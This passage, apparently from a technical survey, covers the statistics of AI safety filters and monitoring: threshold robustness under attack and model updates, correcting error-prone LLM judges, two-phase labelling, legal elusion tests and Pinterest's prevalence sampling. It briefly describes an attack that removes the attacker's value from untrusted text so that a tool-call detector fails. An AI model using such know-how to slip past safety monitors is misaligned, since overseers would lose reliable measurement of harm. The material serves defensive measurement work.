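Rahman and colleagues also tested fixed thresholds against changes in attacks or models. They set thresholds under one set of conditions and applied them unchanged to eight others, with a limit of 2% on harmful values getting through in high-risk parts. Separate thresholds for each part met the limit every time, while a single threshold, calibrated by conformal risk control on the average, met it 57.5% of the time.

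The conformal correction made no difference while the separate thresholds for each part stayed frozen, so the robustness came from the separation. The correction helped only after recalibration on labelled data from the new conditions, when it raised the share of cases within the limit from 89.4% to 97.5%.

The separate thresholds were also strict, blocking or changing 30.6% of harmless values under the new conditions. This probably gave them a margin that a more permissive filter would not have.

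Removing the attacker's exact value from the untrusted text the agent reads was a different and much more damaging kind of attack. The detector compares a value in the tool call with that text, and after the removal it ranked harmful values worse than chance. A single threshold frozen before the change then let through 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating the separate thresholds with new labels restored the guarantee and brought the rate down to 0.04%, but the filter then blocked or changed 84% of harmless values.

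Rahman and colleagues give a general bound for such changes. If a threshold meets the limit ε on the old data, the error rate on new data is at most ε plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. This bound provides little protection when harm is rare. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, a distance of 0.001 raises the bound to about 1 in 990.

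Updating a model can also invalidate a threshold, even if the inputs stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

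AUROC, the usual measure of a classifier's quality, would not have revealed the problem. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and it changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. An update that raises every score equally leaves AUROC unchanged because the ranking stays the same, but it pushes harmless prompts over the threshold.

In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, rescoring stored harmless prompts and resetting the threshold brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This required no new labels, because the prompts were still harmless. To restore a limit on misses, the operator would also have to rescore stored harmful examples. Rescoring may not be enough for a filter on outputs, because an updated generator may produce kinds of harm that the stored examples do not include.

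An operator could instead keep adjusting the threshold as errors come to light. Kotte tested a method that does this, calibrating it on one dataset and then applying it to another. The error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases, the same number as with a fixed threshold. The new datasets were difficult, with base error rates of at least 40%, so any method would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers to meet the target. The method worked better when conditions changed gradually, cutting the share of violations from 60% to 4% in one test.

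Kotte proves that if a system learns about errors only in the outputs it releases, it cannot guarantee their error rate under arbitrary changes unless it releases nothing. A monitor that also received labels for withheld outputs had no violations in the same 16 cases. Using such a monitor with a safety filter would mean labelling a stream of both blocked and released outputs for as long as the filter runs.

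### Thresholds from costs

Instead of fixing an error rate, an operator can decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Let λ be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. If an output has probability p of being harmful, releasing it costs λp on average and blocking it costs 1 − p. Blocking is cheaper when

p > 1/(1 + λ)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block any output with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. This rule uses the value of the estimated probability of harm, p, and not just its rank, so it requires calibrated scores.

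The scores must also be calibrated to the traffic being filtered. Scores calibrated on a benchmark where half the items are harmful are far too high for traffic with a base rate of 0.1%. For λ = 1,000, the right threshold on those scores is about 0.5 for this traffic. A threshold of 0.001 would block outputs with as little as a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful.

Hu recommends temperature scaling on a held-out set to get calibrated thresholds. About half the items in Hu's benchmark are harmful, so the resulting probabilities would still need adjusting for real traffic. Dedicated guard models were better calibrated than general-purpose models, but their expected calibration error still averaged 0.13 on datasets with no known overlap with their training data.

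Calibration can be far worse on unfamiliar inputs. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that a new guard model's calibration error on unseen formats and policies was 35 percentage points lower than the smallest Qwen3Guard model's, so the Qwen3Guard model's error must have been at least 35 points. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard also made relatively many mistakes with more than 90% confidence. If the classifier confidently rates a harmful output as safe, the output will pass under almost any threshold chosen by weighing missed harmful outputs against wrongly blocked safe ones.

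An operator with separate sets of harmful and harmless examples can avoid using the scores as probabilities. The average cost per output, in units of one false alarm, is

(1 − π)α + λπβ

The operator can measure α and β at each threshold, estimate π from traffic, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. Hu uses this formula to compare moderators. When both errors are weighted equally and the base rate is at most 5%, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest total in the main comparison, despite missing 54% of harmful items. Under those assumptions, however, releasing everything would give an even lower total.

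A filter is worth using only if λ exceeds the number of harmless outputs it blocks for each harmful one it blocks. In the million-output example, this number is 9,990/950, or about 10.5. For OLMo-2-7B, at the same base rate of 0.1%, it is about 213. If the base rate halves, both break-even figures double, and the threshold that minimises expected loss rises even though the filter has not changed. A threshold that limits the miss rate can stay the same, as long as the harmful outputs are still of the same kind.

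## Measuring the harmful rate with an AI judge that makes errors

Labelling 300,000 outputs takes people about 5,000 hours, so operators often use a judge, a language model that labels outputs for measurement. The judge also makes errors, and a low count of harmful outputs may only mean that it missed most of them. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) measured this problem in an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's defects were mostly mishandled orders, but the same arithmetic applies to harmful text.

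A program generated test conversations in English and Mandarin, with five to nine customer messages each. A judge scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. Separately, an automated gate passed or failed each conversation. An analyst then read every message and agent action, and counted a problem as a pattern only if it recurred.

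In one batch, the automated system caught two of the nine patterns the analyst found, or 22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%. Across all batches, it caught about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

Most of these misses came from how the developers had connected the parts. The gate reacted only to crashes and a few hard-coded checks, and did not use the judge's scores. In 220 conversations the judge noted a suspected bug 125 times, yet the gate passed every one. Of the 114 notes about order confirmation or the contents of the cart, the judge filed 113 under brand tone because it had no better category for them. The one-in-five figure therefore describes the whole pipeline and is weak evidence of whether the language model can recognise a defect. An operator who sees only the final count can't tell whether the model failed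 to recognise a defect or the rest of the pipeline failed to act on it.

A count of zero is especially uninformative. If the gate flags none of 100 conversations, the rule of three puts the share it would flag below 3%, but the share with defects could be higher. If the gate catches at least 20% of defective conversations, the defect rate is at most 3% / 0.2, or 15%. If it might catch none of them, any defect rate is possible, and only human labels can show that it catches some.

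### Correcting the flagged share

When a judge does flag some outputs, an operator who knows its error rates can correct the count. Let Se be the judge's sensitivity, Sp its specificity and q the share of released outputs it flags. (These symbols keep the judge's errors apart from the filter's β and α.) The flagged outputs are the harmful ones it catches plus the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

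q = Se · ρ + (1 − Sp)(1 − ρ)

This is the formula for a factory's apparent defect rate in different symbols. Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides leaves ρ(Se + Sp − 1) on the right, so

ρ = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It works only if Se + Sp is greater than 1, meaning the judge flags a larger share of harmful outputs than of harmless ones. If the judge flags fewer outputs than its false-alarm rate alone would predict, the estimate is negative and the operator reports zero.

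The correction can be large. Zhang and colleagues calculate a true defect rate between 29% and 56% for a system that flags 10% of conversations and catches about a fifth of the defective ones. They give a range mainly because they had not measured the specificity and assumed it was between 95% and 100%.

For a filter's output, suppose the judge reads 100,000 released outputs and flags 150, or 0.15%. On labelled examples it caught 80 of 100 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 5 of 5,000 harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 99.9%. The corrected rate is (0.0015 − 0.001) / 0.799, or 0.06%. The estimated counts are:

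| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 13 | 63 |
| Harmless | 100 | 99,837 | 99,937 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

Two thirds of the flags are false alarms, so the estimate depends heavily on subtracting the right number of them. The judge's false-alarm rate is based on only five errors in 5,000, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.03% to 0.23%. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.03%, the corrected harmful rate is about 0.15%. If the false-alarm rate is above 0.15%, false alarms alone could account for all the flags, and the corrected harmful rate is zero. This range, from zero to about 0.15%, reflects only the uncertainty about specificity.

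Sensitivity matters much less here. Across its exact interval of 71% to 87%, the corrected rate ranges only from 0.057% to 0.071%. For this reason, Pinterest sizes its validation samples by the number of harmless items they need, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026). When false alarms are far rarer than flags, Pinterest prefers monitoring the judge's error rates to always applying the correction.

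The problem is worse when the harmful rate is lower. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 27,000 would produce OpenAI's figure for self-harm content in ChatGPT traffic, 3.7 per 100,000, even if the traffic contained no such content.

### Intervals and where to spend labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine all three sources of uncertainty in one interval. With n judged outputs, m₀ labelled harmless examples and m₁ labelled harmful ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

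[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − ρ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + ρ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Because the approximation is poor for small counts, the method first adds about two flagged and two unflagged outputs to the judged sample, and one correct and one incorrect verdict to each labelled set. It also shifts the centre slightly and cuts the interval off at 0 and 1. In the example, the interval runs from zero to about 0.17%, and more than 90% of the variance comes from the specificity term. Judging more outputs would shrink only the first term.

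The same formula shows how to divide a fixed number of labels. Lee and colleagues recommend

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/q − 1) · √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se))

In the example, this gives 47 harmless labels for every harmful one. Minimising the variance directly gives about 126, mainly because the rule uses the flagged share in place of the harmful share, and here the flagged share is more than twice as large. They suggest first estimating the judge's error rates from a small pilot, for example with ten harmful and ten harmless examples. That is too few for a safety judge, because ten harmless examples can't distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 5%.

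An operator with too few labels to measure the judge's error rates can instead assume limits on them and fit the failure rate while keeping the error rates within those limits, as in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). The reliability of the estimate then depends on the assumed limits.

People who label examples to calibrate a judge could instead label a random sample of released outputs and count the harmful ones directly. Lee and colleagues compare the two methods, given the same number of human labels and unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and no higher than 85%, the corrected estimate doesn't have lower variance than the direct one, whatever the harmful rate. If both are 99.9%, the judge helps only when the harmful rate is at least 0.1%.

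For rare harm, their condition simplifies to roughly

1 − Sp < ρ · Se(2Se − 1)

A judge with 80% sensitivity therefore makes the estimate more precise only if its false-alarm rate is below about half the harmful rate. In the example, the false-alarm rate is 1.6 times the harmful rate, so the operator would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and labelling a random sample of outputs.

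Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. On both benchmarks, the judge picks the better of two answers, and the two possible verdicts are far closer to equally common than harmful and harmless outputs are among those a filter releases.

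### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the judge's labels without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the same outputs, and the operator subtracts the judge's average error in that sample from its overall flag rate. Suppose that in a random 5,000 of the 100,000 outputs, the judge flags eight and people find three harmful. The judge has overcounted by 5 in 5,000, or 0.1%. Subtracting this from the judge's overall rate of 0.15% gives an estimate of 0.05%.

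A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the judge gets:

ρ = h + λ(q − qₘ)

Here h is the harmful share of the labelled sample, and qₘ is the share of that sample that the judge flags. With λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the judge, and with λ = 1 it is the ordinary PPI estimate. When the judged outputs far outnumber the labelled ones, the best λ is the harmful share among flagged outputs minus the harmful share among unflagged ones. In the example, this difference is about one third, so the estimate becomes 0.06% + (0.15% − 0.16%)/3, or 0.057%.

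*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that in large samples PPI always has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best λ has an even lower variance, and no well-behaved estimator can improve on it without further assumptions. The paper's formulas give the following label requirements for the example, assuming that judge verdicts are unlimited and that the labelled outputs are drawn at random.

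| Method | Human labels for equal precision |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 10,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | about 27,500 |
| PPI | about 18,000 |
| PPI++ | about 7,300 |

With the right weight, even a judge whose flags are mostly wrong reduces the number of labels needed by about a quarter. These figures are rough for rare harm, because they rely on large-sample approximations and 7,300 labels would include only four or five harmful outputs. Chen and colleagues' simulations covered only true rates from 10% to 90%.

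In those simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. For a judge with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. On Chatbot Arena votes, with human labels for about 40 to 50 comparisons per pair of models, the average 90% interval from PPI++ was 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The average Rogan–Gladen interval was 76 to 96 points wide, which leaves almost every win rate possible.

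The older correction has the advantage that its labels need not come from the traffic being measured. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when the labelled set has a different share of harmful examples than the traffic, while PPI does not. Suppose the operator labels a benchmark in which half the outputs are harmful, and the judge flags 40% of it, an undercount of 10 percentage points. PPI adds those 10 points to the estimate for real traffic, raising it from 0.15% to about 10%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is still 0.06%, provided the judge has the same error rates on the benchmark and the traffic.

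### One calibration set for several models

If a judge's error rates never changed, an operator could measure them once and reuse them for every new version of the generator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when they do change. If the operator measured the error rates on model B and applies them to model A, the bias in A's corrected rate is

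[ρ(Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − ρ)(Sp_A − Sp_B)] / (Se_B + Sp_B − 1)

where ρ is A's true rate. When harm is rare, the first term nearly vanishes and the difference in specificity passes almost undiluted into the estimate. If the judge's false-alarm rate is 0.1% on the old model and 0.2% on the new one, a true harmful rate of 0.06% looks like 0.19%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, makes the bias larger for weak judges.

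Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. Two AI judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read a model's reasoning with its final answer removed and judged whether the reasoning was right. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen's answers made the result worse, putting Gemma 3 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). Mistral Large had marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma 3's.

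Labelling Gemma's answers separately removed the false confidence but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, which also used labels from both models, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between models, before trusting a shared calibration set. This check can warn of a problem but can't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still made Gemma 3 look clearly worse than the other model, even though the two performed nearly equally.

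Safety judges show similar shifts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two judges on 5.3 million outputs and found biases of up to 24% across models. In Eiras, Zemour and colleagues' *Know Thy Judge* (2025), changing only the style of the outputs raised a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* proposes having people check about 100 examples for each new attack or defence. That would reveal a shift of this size, but not the shift from 0.1% to 0.2% in the example. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift, an operator would need about 23,500 labelled harmless outputs from each model. The check would then require more labels than sharing was meant to save.

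### Easy cases and hard cases

A judge's sensitivity can also change while the generator stays the same. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect, which Ransohoff and Feinstein first described in 1978. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that many diseases range from barely present to severe, and that tests err mostly on people near the line between having the disease and not having it. A test's sensitivity therefore depends on what share of the sick people are borderline cases. A pregnancy test would appear more sensitive in an antenatal clinic than in the general population, because few women at the clinic are in the earliest days of pregnancy.

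In simulations of two populations, 20% of people in each had the disease. Sensitivity was 85% when the underlying trait followed a single bell curve, with many people near the line between sick and healthy, and 98% when sick and healthy people formed separate groups.

A safety filter creates this problem for the judge because it catches blatant harm more often than subtle harm. In the earlier example of a million outputs, suppose 900 of the 1,000 harmful outputs are blatant and 100 are subtle, and the filter misses 9 blatant ones and 41 subtle ones. If the judge catches 95% of blatant harm and 40% of subtle harm, its sensitivity is about 90% on all 1,000 harmful outputs but about 50% on the 50 that got past the filter.

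*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found a drop of about this size between real classifiers. Jev, a commercial safety judge, confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 11% of the 267, including 15 of the 30 that Jev passed. If its errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have missed only about three of those 30. WildGuard missed 12% of the 267, including 16 of the 30.

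In a separate test on ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, no language-model judge, including the most capable, caught more than one. The exact 95% interval for one in ten is 0.3% to 45%, so the true sensitivity on such cases is uncertain but almost certainly below half. A judge from a different developer may share fewer of the filter's errors, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models also tend to make the same mistakes.

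An operator who measures the judge on a public benchmark will therefore probably overstate its sensitivity on released outputs. In the running example, using a sensitivity of 50% instead of 80% raises the corrected rate from 0.06% to 0.10%. The right test set would consist of harmful outputs that the filter has passed. Paid testers can produce some, but these may differ from the ones ordinary users receive.

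### Checking only what the judge flags

Reviewers who want to save time tend to start with the flagged outputs. In the example, they would read 150 outputs and find 50 harmful ones, but none of the 13 harmful outputs that the judge missed. The judge would have caught every harmful output they knew of, so they would measure its sensitivity as 100%.

Medical studies have the same problem, called verification bias, when doctors follow up mainly on positive tests. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients scanned for cancer.

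| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and only 40 of the 400 with normal ones. The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, applies the cancer rate found in each group's biopsies to the whole group. That gives 50/75 × 100, or about 67 cancers among the patients with abnormal scans, and 5/40 × 400, or 50, among those with normal ones. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%. The method assumes that the decision to do a biopsy depends only on the scan result.

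The correction is unstable when the biopsies find few missed cancers. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also recalculated the corrected sensitivity in a published study of a cervical cancer test. The study had reported 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced that to 70%.

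*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, has a similar gap. A judge called StrongREJECT first screened the outputs of models under attack, and people labelled only the 6,642 outputs it flagged, because labelling the rest would have used up the budget on harmless refusals. The audit then multiplies an attack's reported success rate by the share of flagged outputs that are really harmful. This correction removes false alarms but does not add the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed.

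The selection also affects the audit's main finding, that four other judges did only slightly better than chance. StrongREJECT had already wrongly scored every harmless output in the set as harmful. The finding therefore shows the judges' accuracy on difficult cases, and their accuracy on ordinary outputs could be much higher.

### Labelling in two phases

The operator can avoid both verification bias and the need to know the judge's error rates by having people label in two phases. They check every output the judge flags, then label a random sample of those it doesn't flag. If they confirm F harmful outputs among the flagged ones, and find x in a random sample of m from the U unflagged ones, the estimated number of harmful outputs is

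F + U · x/m

In the example, reviewers check the 150 flagged outputs and confirm that 50 are harmful. They then label 5,000 of the 99,850 unflagged outputs, with about a 53% chance of finding no harmful ones. If they find none, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that the judge missed fewer than 60 harmful outputs, so the residual rate in this batch is between 0.05% and 0.11%. With a similar number of labels, the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from zero to 0.17%.

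The clearer benefit of two-phase sampling is its firm lower limit on the harmful rate. A plain random sample of 5,150 outputs would contain about three harmful ones, which gives an upper confidence bound of 0.15%. The two-phase upper bound is about the same if the unflagged sample contains one harmful output, and slightly higher if it contains two.

The same data can't establish the judge's sensitivity, which is really 80% in this example. Each harmful output in the sample represents about 20 in the whole batch, so the estimated sensitivity is 100% if reviewers find none, 71% if they find one and 56% if they find two. Cronin and Vickers describe the same instability. It matters less here because the operator can bound the harmful rate without knowing the sensitivity.

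Nearly all the labelling effort goes into the unflagged outputs, because the harmful outputs the judge misses are scattered through a much larger group than its false positives. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) makes the same point about two-phase labelling in social-science data. Showing that fewer than 1 in 20,000 unflagged outputs is harmful takes about 60,000 labelled outputs with no harmful ones among them. A more sensitive judge makes such a sample more likely, but doesn't change the number of labels needed.

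Because the human labels come from the same batch as the estimate, the method works even if the judge's errors change from one model to the next, but the labels must be right. If reviewers mislabel one in 5,000 harmless outputs as harmful, the sample will contain one such error on average, which adds 20 outputs to the estimate. A second reviewer should therefore reread every apparent miss.

Harm that the reviewers miss is harder to correct for. When two people in Zhang and colleagues' study independently labelled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with only eight in common. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that calibrating a judge on imperfect labels measures its agreement with the annotator, not its accuracy. If reviewers catch only four in five harmful outputs, the upper bound rises from 0.11% to about 0.14%.

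## Sampling released content at Pinterest

Lawyers in the United States run a similar check on documents. Each side in a lawsuit must hand over documents relevant to the case, and a large company may have millions to search. Its lawyers use keyword searches or a classifier to choose which ones to read, and set the rest aside. To find out what they missed, they read a random sample of the rest. The share of set-aside documents that are relevant is called the elusion, and the check is called an elusion test. The outputs a safety filter releases correspond to the set-aside documents, because the classifier flagged neither.

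### Elusion tests

The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois approved such a test in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), a dispute over drug prices. The plaintiffs had asked for a random sample with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, which, as *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out, amounts to asking for about 2,400 documents. The 2% margin is for the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant. If none of the 2,400 is relevant, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.125% on the share of relevant documents, which is far below 2% but still allows 1,250 in a million.

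Maura Grossman (2018) set out a fuller protocol in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, where she was special master, an official who helps the judge settle disputes. Lawyers who use a classifier draw 2,000 random documents from those it excluded, 500 from those reviewers marked relevant and 500 from those they marked irrelevant. An expert reads all 3,000 as one batch, without knowing which group each document came from. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* warns that if reviewers can guess the earlier verdict, nobody can bound the resulting error. People who label released outputs have the same problem if they know the filter passed all of them, so mixing in some blocked outputs would help.

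If the classifier excluded a million documents, each relevant one in the sample of 2,000 represents 500. If the expert finds none, up to about 1,500 relevant documents may remain. If the lawyers found 50,000 relevant documents, their recall is at least 97%, but if they found 1,000, it could be as low as 40%. Webber (2012) warned in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that a small sample with no relevant documents can give a false impression of perfect recall. Grossman's order describes an estimated recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but a safety filter held to that standard could miss 30% of the harmful content.

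Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that labels on the selected documents alone can't bound the number missed, because every excluded document could be relevant without changing any of those labels. Their guarantees also require the lawyers to finalize the search before anyone reads the sample. If the lawyers add search terms to catch relevant documents found in the sample, they need a fresh sample to test the new search.

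### Counting views

An elusion test counts each document once, but social media companies count views because they want to know how often people see violations. Facebook (2019) explains that a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter its sample as a post with one. It calls the share of views that went to violating content "prevalence." This is a residual rate in which each post counts once per view.

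According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), at least two people label every sampled item, and a third breaks ties. The report puts hate speech at 0.02% to 0.03% of Facebook views in the last quarter of 2021. Where violations are very rare, as with terrorist propaganda, Meta gives only an upper bound, "at most 0.05%". By the rule of three, about 6,000 labelled views with no violations would support that bound.

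### Steering the sample with risk scores

Most labels in a random sample of views go to harmless posts. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest samples suspicious posts more often without distorting its estimate. Every post that somebody viewed that day gets a sampling weight:

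w = vᵃ(sᵇ + c)

Here v is the post's number of views, and s is a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. The small constant c ensures that even a post with a score near zero has some chance of selection. Pinterest sets both exponents, a and b, to 1. The probability that any one draw picks the post is its share of the total weight:

p = w / Σw

A language model then labels each of the m sampled posts. With y = 1 for a violation and y = 0 otherwise, the estimated prevalence is

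Σ(vy/p) / Σ(v/p)

where both sums run over the sampled posts. This is the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator, based on work that Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published in 1943.

Dividing by p keeps the scores from biasing the sums. A post with draw probability p appears mp times on average in m draws, and each appearance adds v/p to the bottom sum. Its average contribution is therefore mv, whatever its score. A violating post also adds mv on average to the top sum. Both sums are still right on average if the scores are ten times too high or rank posts badly. Their ratio has a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. The operator needs to know only the draw probabilities it used, not the true probability that a post violates the rules.

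For example, suppose that 5% of views go to posts with a score of 0.5 and 95% to posts with a score of 0.05. The violating share is 2% of views in the first group and 0.02% in the second, so the true prevalence is 0.119%. With c close to zero, 10,000 draws give these results on average:

| | High-scoring posts | Low-scoring posts |
|---|---|---|
| Draws | 3,448 | 6,552 |
| Violations found | 69 | 1.3 |
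| Relative weight of each draw in the estimate | 1 | 10 |

The estimate is (69 + 13) / (3,448 + 65,520), or 0.119%, although the scores are 25 times too high in one group and 250 times too high in the other. Sampling by views alone would find only 12 violations on average, and its 95% interval would be about 1.7 times as wide.

Pinterest can draw the sample as the data stream in. For each post, the system picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(U)/w. It keeps the m posts with the smallest results. This method never picks the same post twice, so its selection probabilities are approximate, but Dobi and colleagues found that the estimates were similar in large populations.

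### Effective sample size

Unequal weights can make an estimate unstable, because a few heavily weighted posts may dominate it. A standard warning sign is the effective sample size, which Leslie Kish introduced for surveys:

ESS = (Σk)² / Σk², where k = v/p

If every draw has the same weight, the ESS equals the number of draws. In the example, it is about 7,200 out of 10,000.

For rare violations, the ESS is a poor measure of precision because it doesn't depend on the labels. Steering narrowed the interval by 40%, but judging by the ESS of 7,200 alone, it would seem to have made the estimate worse. Dobi and colleagues use the ESS to plan sample sizes, approximating the 95% interval as the estimate ± 1.96 · √(prevalence / ESS). Their own simulation shows how much this can overstate the interval's width. They created 300,000 artificial posts, about 0.5% of them violating, and repeatedly drew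 samples of 10,000 with different values of the score exponent b.

| Score exponent b | Effective sample size | Interval width, relative to b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (scores ignored) | 10,000 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 4,300 | 1 |
| 2 | 800 | 0.85 |
| 4 | about 100 | 2.9 |

Raising b from 0 to 1 cut the ESS by more than half but nearly halved the interval's width, because the violating share of the sample rose from 0.5% to 1.9%. With b = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but a few extreme weights dominated each estimate, and the estimates were 7.5% too high on average. The paper recommends the smallest exponent that finds enough violations.

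In another simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the scores worse at separating violating posts from harmless ones. The average error stayed below 0.3%, but the intervals widened by 27% with moderately degraded scores and by 63% with severely degraded ones. The ESS barely changed, so Pinterest also monitors how many violations each sample contains.

Even the severely degraded scores were useful, averaging 0.50 for violating posts and 0.29 for harmless ones. The simulation did not include a type of violation that the model confidently scores as safe. Misleading scores may make score-based sampling less precise than uniform sampling. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports a case in which it was much less precise, because some sampling probabilities were extreme. The paper proposes mixing the two methods in proportions based on an estimate of how good the scores are.

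Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, limit the damage differently. They divide the data into groups, allocate labels to each group in proportion to its size, and use scores only to choose items within a group. On breast cancer data, sampling by score alone was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling, while the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient. On one set of handwritten digits, grouping reduced efficiency from 3.44 times that of random sampling to 2.20 times.

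### Labels and false positives

Pinterest has run the system daily for over a year in several policy areas. In the three areas reported, using the scores made the violating share of the sample 6 to 11 times as high for the same labelling budget. Replacing human reviewers with a language model made labelling about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper, with decision quality that the paper calls comparable.

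In one policy area, the models' recall ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it. A majority vote of three models did better, with F1 scores 1.8 and 0.6 points below the single reviewer's in two areas. A majority vote of three people beat the single reviewer in both areas. Pinterest checks a sample of the labels against human judgement and retests the labeller on examples labelled by experts.

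As with the judge in the earlier example, false positives distort the estimate more than misses do when violations are rare. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate would report 0.19%, almost double the true figure. Its false positives and misses would cancel out only at a prevalence of about 1%. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to reduce false positives while keeping recall acceptable. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

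Weighting increases the effect a single mistake can have on the estimate. In the earlier example, one false positive on a low-scoring post would raise the estimate by 0.0145 percentage points, or about an eighth of the true prevalence. Pinterest looks for days when a few heavily weighted posts dominate the result.

Pinterest keeps its absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can reproduce the simulations but can't check the published gains against actual prevalence. The content is users' posts rather than a model's outputs. The sampling formulas apply to both, but the gains depend on how well the scores predict violations.

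### Watching the rate over time

A daily estimate is useful mainly for detecting changes. Pinterest averages its estimates over seven days and alerts staff when the weekly figure shifts by more than a set amount. If the daily 95% interval extends h on either side of the estimate and errors on different days are independent, comparing two separate weeks gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.76h. When h is 10% of the estimate, the detectable change is 7.6%. Dobi and colleagues treat this as the best case, because errors on neighbouring days may be related. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, they list detectable changes of 5% to 6.5%.

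A change in measured prevalence may come from the labels rather than the content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) show the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. When Pinterest's estimate jumps, the system relabels the same posts, and experts examine the violations that most influence the estimate before anyone treats the rise as real.

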